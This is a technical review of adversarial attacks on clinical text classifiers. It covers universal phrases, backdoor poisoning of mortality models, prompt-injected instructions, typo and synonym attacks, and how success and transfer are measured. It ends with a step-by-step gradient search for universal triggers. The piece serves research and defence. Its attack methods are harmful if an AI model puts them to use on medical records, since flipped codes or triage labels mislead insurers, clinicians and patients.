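# Adversarial phrases that flip clinical text classifications: how they are built and why they carry over between models

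## What an adversarial phrase is and how its success is measured

A clinical text classifier is a model that assigns labels to medical text. Hospitals, insurers and medical researchers use such models for tasks like assigning diagnosis codes to a discharge summary for billing, or a level of urgency to a nurse's note from the emergency department. An adversarial phrase is a short piece of text that, when added to a document, makes the classifier give a wrong label even though the correct label has not changed.

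Medical labels affect payment and treatment, so people may have reasons to tamper with them. It is also puzzling that a phrase built against one model sometimes works on another that the attacker never used. Few experiments use real clinical notes, and much of the technique comes from work on ordinary text such as reviews and news stories. A hospital can learn much less from a success on film reviews than from one on patient notes, with abstracts of medical papers somewhere in between.

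### What clinical text classifiers do

In diagnosis coding, which has the most direct link to payment, the model turns a free-text record into codes from a standard list, often several per document. Triage models rank patients by urgency. Risk models use the notes to estimate whether a patient will die in hospital or return soon after discharge. Other classifiers sort medical abstracts by disease or topic, which is convenient for experiments because abstracts are public and patient records mostly are not. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026) reviewed 65 studies from 2020 to the third quarter of 2024. Clinical decision support was the most common application, with 29 papers, and clinical notes were the most common kind of text.

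The oldest design still in use is the bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. It counts the words in a note, multiplies each count by a weight learned from labelled examples, and adds up the results. A convolutional network turns words into lists of numbers and slides small filters along the text, so it can respond to a short run such as "no evidence of" as a unit. BERT-type models represent each word in a way that depends on the words around it. Developers first train such a model on a large body of text, then train it further on labelled examples of one task to produce a fine-tuned classifier. A prompted language model needs no training on the task. The developer writes an instruction, pastes in the note, and takes the model's reply as the label.

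In Sakai and Lam's review, 35 of the papers fine-tuned a model and 17 relied on prompts (they count BERT as a large language model, which not everyone does). Both approaches are still in use. Kondadadi and Ortega (2026), in *L2D-Clinical*, compared them by F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On spotting harmful drug reactions in sentences from published case reports, the fine-tuned BioBERT scored 0.911 and a prompted GPT-5-nano 0.765. On treatment outcomes in hospital discharge summaries, GPT-5-nano did better, scoring 0.967 against 0.887 for the fine-tuned ClinicalBERT. That second result deserves some caution, because the correct labels were those on which two other language models agreed, and language models may label text in similar ways.

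Input length also affects whether an attack succeeds. Kondadadi and Ortega capped ClinicalBERT's input at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used discharge notes averaging 4,042 tokens from MIMIC-III, a research collection of de-identified intensive-care records. A phrase at the end of such a note would not reach a model that keeps only the first 512 tokens, so the attack would fail for a reason unrelated to the model's robustness.

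### One flip, worked by hand

Suppose a bag-of-words model decides whether a note describes a patient who needs urgent review. It computes a score

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where xᵢ is the number of times word i occurs, wᵢ is that word's weight and b is a constant. It then converts the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A score above zero gives a probability above one half and the label "urgent". The note in question scores +2.0, and "urgent" is correct. An attacker adds three words, each with a negative weight.

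| Text | Weight of the new word | Score | Probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original note | – | +2.0 | 0.88 |
| With one added word | −0.9 | +1.1 | 0.75 |
| With two added words | −0.8 | +0.3 | 0.57 |
| With three added words | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.43 |

The label flips, though none of the three words could have flipped it alone. Whether a label flips depends on the margin, which is the correct label's score minus its nearest rival's. With a single score and two labels, the rival's score is zero, so the margin was 2.0, and the phrase reduced it by 2.3.

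The same three words lower every note's score by 2.3, regardless of the rest of the note. They therefore flip every urgent note that scores below 2.3, while a note at +2.5 stays urgent with a probability of 0.55. A phrase that flips many documents is called a universal phrase. In a linear model, its success rate is the share of urgent notes whose scores are smaller than the amount it subtracts. The phrase doesn't flip notes that are correctly classified as non-urgent, because it moves their scores further from the boundary.

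In the other designs, a word has no fixed effect on the scores. In a BERT-type model, its effect depends on the words around it, so an attacker has to search for a phrase and test it on many notes. In these models too, a phrase flips the label when it shifts the scores against the correct label by more than that label's margin.

### Attacks that resemble it

A replacement attack changes words already in the document. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) illustrate one with a note about a patient with a history of "back pain" and chronic alcohol "abuse". Replacing these terms with "lumbago" and "dependence" lowers the output of an opioid-risk model from high to low. The model is hypothetical, so the example doesn't measure how well such an attack works. An adversarial phrase, by contrast, is added to the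 note and leaves every original word in place, so all the evidence for the correct label is still there when the model gets it wrong.

A backdoor is planted through the training data. In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) added a meaningless string (their illustration uses "mn" and "cf") to some MIMIC-III training notes, changed those notes' labels, and fine-tuned four BERT-type models on the mixture to predict hospital deaths. The models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary notes, but when a note contained the string, they gave the attackers' chosen label about 90% of the time. An adversarial phrase, by contrast, works on a model that its developers trained honestly. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, also distinguish corrupting what a model has learned from manipulating a single input.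 Researchers use "trigger" for both the planted string and a universal adversarial phrase, and "suffix" for a universal phrase that goes at the end of the text.

Yang and colleagues left the notes unchanged throughout their study. In one half of it, they also left the model unchanged and added a sentence to the developer's prompt, such as one telling the model to conclude against COVID-19 vaccination. GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every test patient without the added sentence and for 4% with it. Whoever supplies or runs the software could make this change, but someone who can only write in the record could not.

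An instruction inserted into the document is a borderline case. It fits the definition, since it is added text that leaves the correct label unchanged, but many adversarial phrases contain no instructions. An inserted instruction works because a prompted language model receives the developer's instructions and the patient's note as one stream of text, and may follow the instruction in the note. A bag-of-words model would only count the instruction's words.

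### Who could write in the record, and why

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest argument about motive, starting with billing. It points out that most of the data in an American electronic record exists to justify payment, which often depends on particular diagnosis codes. Some providers "upcode", or choose the codes that pay most, and insurers spend heavily on software to catch them. The preprint predicts that insurers will start to require an algorithm's confirmation of certain diagnoses before they pay, so anyone who could manipulate the algorithm could influence the payments. Its experiments are all on images (retinas, chest X-rays, skin lesions), but it suggests by analogy that an attacker could pick words that are "individually truthful" but together bring an anomalously high reimbursement. The preprint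 does not test this kind of adversarial phrase, which is the most troublesome.

The *Science* article adds cases in which the motive is less clearly greed. The Endocrine Society advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for component diseases such as hypertension instead of metabolic syndrome, because insurers tend to reject claims that list both obesity and metabolic syndrome. All the codes on the resulting claim are true. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues also imagine a physician who is certain that a patient needs oxycodone and types "specific phrases" into the record so that the insurer's model approves it. This is the closest example in either work to an adversarial phrase in a patient's note.

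Some of what they foresaw has since happened. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) convened health systems, insurers and federal agencies in January 2026, and its report *Administrative AI* (2026) describes accelerating adoption in billing and in prior authorization, the insurer's advance approval of a treatment. According to PHTI, providers' use of AI is raising the intensity of billing, and health plans have begun to respond by cutting payment levels across the board. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners explains that insurers' software approves some requests automatically and sends the others for closer review. Providers can add clinical detail in the hope of automatic approval, but they don't know what the software looks for. "We're pitching to a black box," she says. Her company handles billing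 for providers, so she has a stake in the dispute, but the incentive she describes is clear. Adding true detail is also good documentation, and no clear line separates it from tampering. Not every insurer would notice a problem, because many do not document the accuracy of the models they deploy, according to Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*.

People with a motive to attack a healthcare AI system do not always have access to it. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, describes several possible attackers. Patients supply some of their own data, more so with telemedicine, and might want to hide a stigmatised condition or move up a surgical waiting list. Clinicians control the model's inputs and can see its outputs. Insurers may have the largest financial stake but little access, so they would probably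 need an accomplice. Criminals can break in from outside.

Hardly any of these people would have white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and to its gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the score. A clinician typically has black-box access, to the outputs only. A doctor's office facing an insurer's model may not be able to test phrases even that way, because every trial is a real claim. It would need a zero-query attack, whose wording is final before the model has answered any attacked input. The obvious way to prepare one is to build the phrase on one's own model (the source model) and hope it also works on the insurer's (the target model). Much of the practical threat therefore depends on whether phrases carry over between models.

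News and web searches in 2026 found no documented case of an adversarial attack in a real clinical record. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues had also written that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. Abtahi and colleagues describe their eight scenarios as threat-modelling projections, "not documented incidents". The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice* (2026), but that entry concerns a demonstration by South Korean researchers that involved no actual patient.

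People have tried to manipulate AI systems with hidden text outside the clinic. OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) records that in 2026 a Connecticut court, which does not use AI, sanctioned a plaintiff for hiding messages to AI systems in his filings. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* reports that the messages were in three-point white type, and cites a study of 196,682 résumés that found hidden instructions in roughly 1%. Those attempts were discovered because they were hidden commands. A phrase made of ordinary clinical words would look like charting, so the absence of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

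### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = decisions that were correct before the addition and wrong after it ÷ decisions that were correct before it

If a model labels 800 of 1,000 notes correctly and adding a phrase makes it mislabel 200 of those 800, the attack success rate (ASR) is 25%. Dividing by all 1,000 notes would give 20%. Accuracy after the attack is a separate measure because it also counts any wrong labels that the phrase corrects.

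Not all authors use this denominator. Yang and colleagues count the positive answers that change under attack, whether or not those answers were correct. Before any attack, GPT-4 recommended vaccination for all of the roughly 200 test patients and Llama-2 70B for 8% of them, so a success rate for the vaccine attack on Llama-2 70B is based on about 16 patients.

Lyu and colleagues define ASR as the share of notes with the planted string that the model assigns to the target class. This can overstate an attack's success when one label dominates. In their test set, 2,748 of 3,107 hospital visits ended with the patient alive, so a model with no backdoor that always answered "alive" would score 88% if one counted every visit. This imbalance probably does not explain their attack's success, because they report the same 90% in the opposite direction, from "alive" to "death".

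A single percentage also doesn't show how many phrases the attacker tried on each note. If each of ten phrases independently flips 5% of notes, an experimenter who counts a note as flipped when any of the ten works will report an ASR of 40%. One universal phrase with an ASR of 40% would be far more serious.

Adding any text to a note can change how a model classifies it, because the addition may push other text past the input limit and, in some models, reduces the influence of the words already there. A study therefore needs a control that inserts neutral text of equal length in the same place. The 2018 preprint by Finlayson and colleagues includes a similar control for images. Their skin lesion model was right on 87.6% of clean photographs. Its accuracy fell to between 0 and 1.4% with an adversarial patch pasted on, and to 67.5% with a patch of the same scale cut from a real photograph,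 a drop of about 20 percentage points.

That control was stricter than neutral filler would be, because the patch came from the image that the model assigned most confidently to the wrong class. The equivalent for text would be a sentence from a real note with the other label. A careful study of clinical text would use both kinds of control, neutral text to test whether any addition would change the classification, and a borrowed sentence to test whether the phrase found by searching works better than ordinary evidence for the other label.

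Prompted language models can give different answers to the same input on different runs. If a model changes its label on 4% of unaltered notes between two runs, an ASR of 6% is mostly noise. To account for this, researchers can run both the original and the altered note several times and compare the rates. Differences of a few points between two attacks also mean little on a small test set. With the roughly 200 notes in Yang and colleagues' test set, a baseline of 88% has a 95% confidence interval of 83% to 92%.

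### Transfer to new documents, new tasks and new models

A phrase may flip the classification of notes that its builder never used in the search, which is transfer to new documents. A phrase that can't do this is hardly universal, so a fair test keeps some documents out of the search. A phrase built against a mortality model may also disturb the predictions of a readmission model, which is transfer to a new task. When researchers write "transfer" without qualification, they usually mean transfer to a new model, where a phrase built against one model (the source) also works on another (the target).

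In medical papers, "transferability" can mean that an attack works on new documents rather than on new models. Yang and colleagues use the word this way when they take an attack developed on MIMIC-III notes and test it on the same models with PMC-Patients, a collection of patient summaries from published articles. Their prompt against vaccination had much less effect on GPT-4 with the published summaries. They suggest this is because those summaries often report how the patient's treatment ended, which leaves less room to speculate about complications.

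Finlayson and colleagues tested transfer between models, again with images. They computed an invisible perturbation on one network and applied it to another that they had trained separately. The second network's accuracy fell to 0.01% for retinas, 15.1% for chest X-rays and 37.9% for skin lesions, compared with zero for all three when they attacked a network directly. Both networks had the same architecture, so this was an easy test of transfer.

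A transfer rate has to be calculated over the notes that the target model labelled correctly before the phrase was added. Some experimenters instead test only the altered notes that already fooled the source model. This can give a much higher rate, but it measures only how often notes that fooled the source model also fool the target. Experimenters also need to run the neutral-text control on the target model, because a fragile model will change its label when almost any text is added.

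### When the added phrase is a real finding

All of this assumes that the correct label has not changed. That is easy to assume with images, since noise that nobody can see does not alter a diagnosis, but any word in a clinical note could be evidence. Adding "crushing chest pain since this morning" to an emergency note should raise its urgency, so a model that raises it is correct. A change is label-preserving only if a competent human reader would still give the original label afterwards, and in medicine only a clinician can judge that.

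It is harder to judge whether a classifier has made an error when the added phrase is false. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in which researchers inserted one fabricated recommendation into real discharge summaries to see how language models handled it. This tests whether a model can detect a falsehood in a plausible record. A competent doctor who trusted the record might act on the same falsehood, so it would be odd to count this as a classifier error. True additions can also be a problem because they may change the correct label. In diagnosis coding, a passing mention of an old operation may require its own code, so when an attack appends the name of another disease, it is unclear whether the original label is still correct.

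The original label is often in doubt. Finlayson and colleagues note that in many cases no single person can say definitively what the true diagnosis is, and that an attacker could target those cases, which are hard to review. When Kondadadi and Ortega had two language models label treatment outcomes, the models disagreed on 16% of the examples, and the researchers dropped them. This gives cleaner labels but probably also removes many borderline notes, where margins tend to be thin. A sounder check is to have clinicians label the altered notes without knowing what was added, and to discard every flip where their label matches the model's new one, which can only lower the reported ASR.

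For predictions of death or readmission, an added phrase should count as label-preserving only if it would not have changed a competent reader's forecast. The label in the data records what happened to the patient, and text added to a note afterwards cannot change that, so every addition preserves the label in a literal sense. But a reader who finds "family has chosen comfort care only" in the record would rightly expect a death, whatever the outcome turned out to be.

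## Disease names, copied notes and edited words in clinical documents

The simplest adversarial phrase is the name of an incorrect label. A classifier that sorts cancer reports by organ has probably learned to associate the word "breast" with breast cancer, so an attacker might add "breast" to a report on a colon tumour to get it misclassified. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, because the possible labels are easy to guess. Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad (2023) tested this attack on real pathology reports in *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*.

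### Appending the name of another cancer

The 6,360 pathology reports came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection. Each had one of 25 labels for the site of the cancer, and the researchers set aside a fifth (1,272 reports) for testing. Pathology reports contain fragments, typos, abbreviations and several fields run together. The paper argues that this makes tampering harder to spot than in clean prose.

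The classifier was a convolutional network with 300 filters, 100 each for runs of three, four and five words. For each filter, the network keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the report, and it computes the scores for the 25 sites from those 300 numbers. A short passage can therefore outweigh the rest of a long report if it activates the right filters more strongly than anything else in the text.

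Fatehi and colleagues added between 1 and 40 copies of a class name to every test report, at the beginning, at the end or at random places. They used the names of a common class, "breast" (134 reports), a middling one, "sarcoma" (31), and a rare one, "leukemia/lymphoma" (6), counting the test reports the network assigned to each class before the attack. Each addition is a universal phrase because every report received the same words. It is also a zero-query attack because the researchers chose the words without using the model's answers.

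With no text added, the network classified 96.2% of the reports correctly. The paper reports micro F1, which equals accuracy when every document has exactly one label.

| Added text | Accuracy, at the beginning | Accuracy, at the end | Accuracy, at random places |
|---|---|---|---|
| "breast", 1 copy | 92.0% | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| "breast", 3 copies | 24.6% | 23.4% | 71.9% |
| "breast", 5 copies | 16.8% | 14.9% | – |
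| "breast", 20 copies | 16.8% | 14.9% | 40.5% |
| "sarcoma", 3 copies | 74.3% | 75.9% | 92.6% |
| "sarcoma", 20 copies | 62.1% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| "leukemia/lymphoma", 3 copies | 78.6% | 79.3% | 94.7% |
| "leukemia/lymphoma", 20 copies | 68.6% | 68.2% | 83.8% |

Adding five copies of "breast" at the end reduced the number of correct decisions from 1,224 to 189. At least 1,035 correct decisions became wrong, an ASR of 85% or more. Most of the 189 decisions that were still correct must have been for breast cancer reports, which this phrase cannot flip.

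Adding more than five copies made no further difference. Fatehi and colleagues observe that adjacent copies do more damage than scattered ones, and the design of the network suggests why. Five copies in a row fill the widest filter, so a sixth gives no filter any new input. Scattered copies rarely fill a filter, and twenty of them did less damage than three in a row. The network's design probably also explains why a single "breast" had the least effect at the very beginning of the text. A filter of width five passes over a word in the middle of the text five times, each in a different context, but over the first word only once.

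The experiment has no control with neutral words, although the weaker class names partly serve as one. One copy of "leukemia/lymphoma" at the beginning left accuracy at 96.4%, so adding a word is not in itself harmful.

The researchers attribute the strength of "breast" to imbalanced data, since a network trained on many breast cancer reports leans towards that answer. They found some support in two-part class names, such as "leukemia/lymphoma", where usually only one part had any effect, and it tended to be the part that occurs more often in the reports ("lymphoma" occurs 90 times and "leukemia" 3 times). Still, three words are too few to isolate the effect of frequency. "Sarcoma" names a type of tumour that can arise in many parts of the body, so the word may be weaker evidence for any one label.

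In the cancer reports, the most common of the three class names was by far the most effective. Raja and Tuwani (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, had expected the opposite. They thought that appending keywords would easily fool a diagnosis-coding model about rare codes but would fail for frequent codes, because a model with plenty of examples should learn more than a few keywords. They therefore left the rare codes out of their experiment and did not test the idea.

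These flips are real errors only if the added word would not change how a reader labels the report. A pathologist who found "breast breast breast" at the end of a report on a colon resection would suspect a slip or a stray template field, and would still label the report as colon. The flips therefore look like real errors, although the paper reports no check by pathologists. Adding the bare word is a fair test because it asserts nothing, but a more natural phrase could change the correct label. "History of breast cancer" leaves the site of the present tumour unchanged, whereas "consistent with a breast primary" means that the tumour in the colon spread from the breast, so a change in the model's label could be justified.

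Fatehi and colleagues also edited class names already in the reports. Scrambling the letters of the three chosen names lowered accuracy to 92.3%. All four ways of scrambling gave the same figure because the network treats any misspelling as an unknown word. Replacing every class name in a report with "breast" lowered accuracy to 37.7%. Three added copies lowered it further, even though replacement also deletes the name of the true site. The replaced words sit apart from each other, so they are weaker for the same reason scattered copies are. The correct label is also less clear, because a report in which every "colon" has become "breast" is partly false and might well mislead a human reader too.

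### Deleting the class names as a defence

As a defence, Fatehi and colleagues trained a new network on reports with all 25 class names removed. They chose to remove words that the model relied on but did not need.

The defence reduced performance on clean reports only slightly. Accuracy fell from 96.2% to 95.4%, which means about ten more reports were misclassified. Macro F1, which gives a rare cancer as much weight as a common one, fell from 0.940 to 0.924. The paper says the defence improves classification of rare cancers, but the drop in macro F1 on clean reports suggests otherwise.

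With three copies of any of the three names added in any of the three positions, the new network still scored 95.4%. This was almost guaranteed, since a network trained without the word "breast" has seen no examples linking it to a label. The paper does not report a harder test, which would be to attack the new network with other words. Such words must exist, because a network that classifies 95% of reports correctly without the class names has learned to rely on other terms (perhaps "mastectomy" or "lobular" for breast cancer). An attacker could append those instead, and deleting them too would eventually remove evidence needed to classify the reports.

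The defended network's clean accuracy shows that the reports contain enough evidence to identify the site almost every time without the class names. The original network had that evidence and the true name of the site, yet adding three words changed its classification in most reports.

The researchers acknowledge that the defence only makes sense when the labels appear as words in the documents. A model that predicts death or readmission has no such list of words to delete.

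### Copying a patient's own notes

An attacker who adds only text already in the record avoids arguments about what the addition means. Clinicians often paste yesterday's note into today's, and templates repeat the same paragraphs, so one more copied paragraph would hardly attract attention. ICD10monitor's *The Clinical Documentation Process has Become Longer, More Repetitive, and Less Informative* reports on a study of almost 3 million outpatient notes at Oregon Health & Science University. Between 2009 and 2018, the median note grew from 401 to 642 words, and the median share of redundant text rose from 47.9% to 58.8%.

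In *"Note Bloat" impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks*, Liu, Capurro and colleagues (2022) studied how duplicated text in notes affects deep-learning models, using four prediction tasks and a public database of patient records. They removed duplicated text by two methods, which usually did little harm to the predictions and sometimes made them significantly better. They then attacked trained models by adding duplicates of notes, and this alone could turn correct predictions into wrong ones.

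Repeating text can change a bag-of-words model's output because the score depends on word counts. Suppose the constant b is −3 and the words of a note contribute +2 in total. The score is −1, which gives a probability of 0.27 and the label "not urgent". If someone pastes the whole note in a second time, every word count doubles. The words now contribute +4, the score becomes +1 and the probability rises to 0.73, so the label changes to "urgent" although the patient's condition is the same.

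A duplicated passage should barely change the output of the network that Fatehi and colleagues attacked, because each filter's strongest response stays the same however often the passage occurs. A model that averages over the text would give more weight to whatever the attacker copied. Copies placed early in the record can also push later findings past a model's input limit.

Duplicates are probably the additions least likely to change the correct label, because they usually give a reader no new facts. But if an attacker copies "febrile overnight" from Monday's note into Tuesday's, the record now describes two nights of fever. An experimenter can avoid this by pasting the copy into the same note or keeping its original date.

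### Typos and synonyms

Replacement attacks are a useful comparison, because they can remove evidence for the correct label instead of having to outweigh it.

Raja and Tuwani used typos to attack a convolutional network that read discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and predicted the 50 most frequent codes in ICD-9, an older edition of the standard list of diagnoses and procedures. They had white-box access, so at each step they used the gradients to find the word with the most influence on the model's error. They then generated every plausible typo of that word (a letter inserted, dropped, swapped with another or replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard) and kept the one that increased the error most.

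Raja and Tuwani measured the share of the model's five top-ranked codes that were correct. It fell from 0.62 before the attack to 0.55 after 10 typos, 0.46 after 20 and 0.38 after 30, in documents that averaged about 1,400 words. Thirty typos in randomly chosen words lowered it only to 0.57. Ordinary careless typing is therefore a minor problem for this model, and most of the damage comes from choosing which words to misspell. The model replaces rare words with a single marker for "unknown", so misspelling "tracheostomy" has much the same effect as deleting it. In one heart-bypass patient's summary, typos in terms such as "coronary artery disease" reduced the number of correct codes in the top five from five to one. In a few other summaries, the typos happened to improve the model's answers.

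In *Utilizing Multimodal Feature Consistency to Detect Adversarial Examples on Clinical Summaries*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2020) attacked a ClinicalBERT model that predicts from discharge summaries whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They were concerned about outside dictation companies, which handle the text before it enters the record. Their stronger attack shifts a word's numerical representation in the direction that increases the model's error, then replaces the word with the real word whose representation is nearest. With at most 8% of the words changed, it succeeded almost 80% of the time. The replacement is not always a synonym, because words with opposite meanings often occur in similar contexts. The paper reports no check by clinicians that the altered summaries kept their meaning.

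The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.45 under the same 8% limit, but it would have fallen to about 0.13 if 80% of the correct decisions had become wrong. The 80% figure and the accuracy figures probably come from different sets of documents.

Wang and colleagues' defence compares the summary with the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. One network extracts features from the text and another from the numbers, and the defence flags the summary when the two disagree by more than a set amount. Reversing the model's answer for flagged summaries raised accuracy under attack from 0.45 to 0.52, which is of little practical use on a yes-or-no question. The principle is still attractive, and it would also apply to added phrases, because changing a note doesn't change the patient's recorded measurements.

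### Attacks on shorter medical texts

Other experiments used biomedical sentences, which are shorter and cleaner than hospital documents. *BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) attacks models that decide whether a sentence from a case report, or a tweet, mentions a harmful drug reaction. The attacker sees the model's probabilities but not its weights. The attack ranks words by how much deleting each one lowers the correct label's probability, then tries replacing them in that order. It replaces the names of drugs and diseases with synonyms from medical vocabularies, treating a name of several words as one unit, so "pulmonary eosinophilia" becomes "Loeffler Syndrome". It masks other words and replaces them with BERT's suggestions. If no synonym works, it tries typos and then writes out numbers as words.

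This lowered the accuracy of BioBERT, a version of BERT trained further on biomedical papers, from 87% to 45% on the case-report sentences. In Mondal's comparison of the separate techniques, scrambling letters alone lowered accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points, about as much as using synonyms alone, which lowered it by 35.

Mondal also asked two domain experts to label altered texts, which is rare in this literature. For texts altered by Mondal's attack, their labels matched the original ones for 90% of the sentences and 94% of the tweets. For TextFooler, a general-purpose attack that swaps influential words for near-synonyms, they matched for 78% and 85%. Some of the mismatches may be the experts' own mistakes, but TextFooler's success rates on medical text could still include quite a few examples whose correct label had changed.

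In *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) tested four BERT-type models on five tasks. Scores fell by an average of 21 points under typos and 19 points under word replacements. The largest drops came in labelling each sentence of a medical abstract as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. On that task, scores fell from 91–93% to 64–72%, depending on the attack.

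The researchers used automatic similarity checks to preserve meaning, but these let through at least one doubtful case. One of their printed examples changes "acute STEMI" (a type of heart attack) to "severe STEMI". In medicine, "acute" means sudden, so a cardiologist would not treat the two words as interchangeable.

They then retrained the models on a mixture of original and altered texts, a defence known as adversarial training. On altered sentences from abstracts, accuracy rose by about 16 points, to between 81% and 86%. Scores on unaltered text also rose, by 2.4 points on average across the tasks and training variants. But the altered texts in the test and training data came from the same attack methods. The gain might be much smaller against an attack that was not in the training data, such as an added phrase.

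Fatehi and colleagues rejected adversarial training for their cancer reports because they expected it to worsen the network's bias towards class names. That seems unlikely, because training on colon reports that contain a stray "breast" but are still labelled colon should teach the network to give the word less weight. They did not run the experiment, so the question is open.

### A newer test and the differences between classifiers

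All of these experiments date from before 2023, and none of them attacked a prompted language model. *Exploiting vulnerabilities of machine learning models in medical text* (Maulana, Basuki and Wardhana, 2025) is more recent, although its attack, TextFooler, dates from 2019. The paper is useful for comparison because it applies this attack to three kinds of classifier trained on the same texts: MedBERT, a BERT model pretrained on medical text; a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees; and a stacked classifier, which feeds the answers of several traditional models into a final one.

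The texts are first-person descriptions of lung complaints, with 10,000 in each of eight categories. All three classifiers scored above 99.9% before the attack. Maulana and colleagues concede that these scores are unrealistic and may reflect overfitting or leakage between the training and test data. The texts are also very different from clinical notes, with obscure words scattered through them for no apparent reason ("i gastrolobium can't outmove breathe").

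In the paper's results table, TextFooler succeeded 85% of the time against MedBERT, 28% against the random forest and 5% against the stacked classifier. The abstract gives 77%, 29% and 5%. A variant that took its replacement words from BERT did worse on all three, succeeding 36% of the time against MedBERT.

The table below sets these results beside the earlier ones on short texts.

| Study | Classifier | Text | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
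|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mondal | Hierarchical attention network, an older recurrent design | Drug-reaction sentences | BBAEG | 83% | 31% |
| Mondal | BERT, SciBERT, BioBERT and ClinicalBERT | Drug-reaction sentences | BBAEG | 81–88% | 45–54% |
| Mondal | RoBERTa, a BERT variant with more pretraining | Drug-reaction sentences | BBAEG | 86% | 70% |
| Moradi and Samwald | Four biomedical BERT-type models | Sentences from abstracts | Typos and word replacements | 91–93% | 64–72% |
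| Maulana and colleagues | MedBERT | Lung complaints | TextFooler | 99.97% | 14.6% |
| Maulana and colleagues | Random forest | Lung complaints | TextFooler | 99.98% | 72.3% |
| Maulana and colleagues | Stacked classifier | Lung complaints | TextFooler | 99.98% | 94.6% |

The studies disagree on which kind of classifier is most vulnerable. The oldest design did worst in Mondal's test, while the traditional models did best in the 2025 test. Differences in the texts, the attacks and the number of changes allowed could easily explain the disagreement.

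Some of the successful attacks from 2025 are doubtful as well. In the paper's main example, TextFooler changed "mucus" to "pus" in a patient's description of a cough, and the classifier's answer changed from obstructive lung disease to a category of infectious disease. Pus is a sign of infection, so the new answer arguably fits the edited text better.

The low success rates against the random forest and the stacked classifier may also overstate how robust those models are. TextFooler decides which words to change by removing them one at a time and measuring how the model's score changes. A random forest often gives exactly the same score after a small change, so the search cannot tell which words matter, and in one of the paper's failed attempts TextFooler left the text unaltered. The attack may have failed only because it could not find the damaging words. An attacker who already had a list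 of such words from another model would not need the scores.

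## Gradient search for one phrase that flips many documents

Most of the words that would mislead a classifier are harder to guess than the name of a common cancer. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) introduced a method that automatically finds such words and combines them into one universal phrase. The search requires white-box access, but anyone can then paste the phrase into a document without access to the model.

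### How the search works

Universal attacks began in image research. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers showed in 2017 that a single faint noise pattern could make a network misclassify most images. An attacker can change a pixel slightly and check whether the result improves, but can only swap a word for another word, since there are no intermediate values between "the" and "fever".

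Wallace and colleagues start by choosing a wrong label, ỹ. They then look for the phrase t that minimises

the average, over many documents x, of L(ỹ, f(t; x))

where f(t; x) is the model's output when t stands in front of document x, and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to ỹ. A loss of 2.3 means a probability of about 0.10, and a loss of 0.1 means about 0.90. The search runs as follows.

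1. Choose a length and fill it with a neutral word, such as "the the the".
2. Put the phrase in front of a batch of documents that share the same correct label, and compute the average loss for the wrong label.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the vector (the list of numbers) that represents each word of the phrase.
4. For each position in the phrase, use the gradient to estimate how much the loss would change if any other word in the vocabulary stood there. Keep the most promising candidates.
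5. Go through the positions from left to right, run the model with the candidates in place, and keep the phrase or phrases with the lowest measured loss. Keeping several at once is called beam search.
6. Take a new batch and repeat until the phrase stops improving.

The fourth step makes the search affordable. If eᵢ is the vector of the current word and g is the gradient at that position, the estimated change from switching to a word with vector e′ is

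(e′ − eᵢ) · g

and the best candidate is the word for which this number is lowest. The formula is a first-order approximation, which means that it treats the loss as a straight slope around the current word. Scoring the whole vocabulary this way takes one short multiplication per word, and Wallace and colleagues report that it costs less than running the model once.

Averaging over a batch of documents makes the phrase universal. A word that lowers the loss on half the documents and raises it on the others has an average effect near zero, so it scores badly. With cross-entropy loss, a document that the model already mislabels with near certainty adds almost nothing to the gradient, so the search concentrates on documents that have not flipped yet.

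### One step, worked by hand

Real word vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the current word has the vector (0, 0) and the average gradient there is (−1.0, 0.5). Increasing the first number then lowers the loss, and increasing the second raises it half as fast. The vocabulary has three other words.

| Candidate's vector | Calculation | Estimated change in loss |
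|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.2) | 0.8 × (−1.0) + (−0.2) × 0.5 | −0.9 |
| (0.3, 0.6) | 0.3 × (−1.0) + 0.6 × 0.5 | 0 |
| (−0.5, 0.4) | (−0.5) × (−1.0) + 0.4 × 0.5 | +0.7 |

The search picks the first word. If the loss was 2.1 before the swap, it would be an estimated 1.2 afterwards, raising the wrong label's average probability from roughly 0.12 to 0.30.

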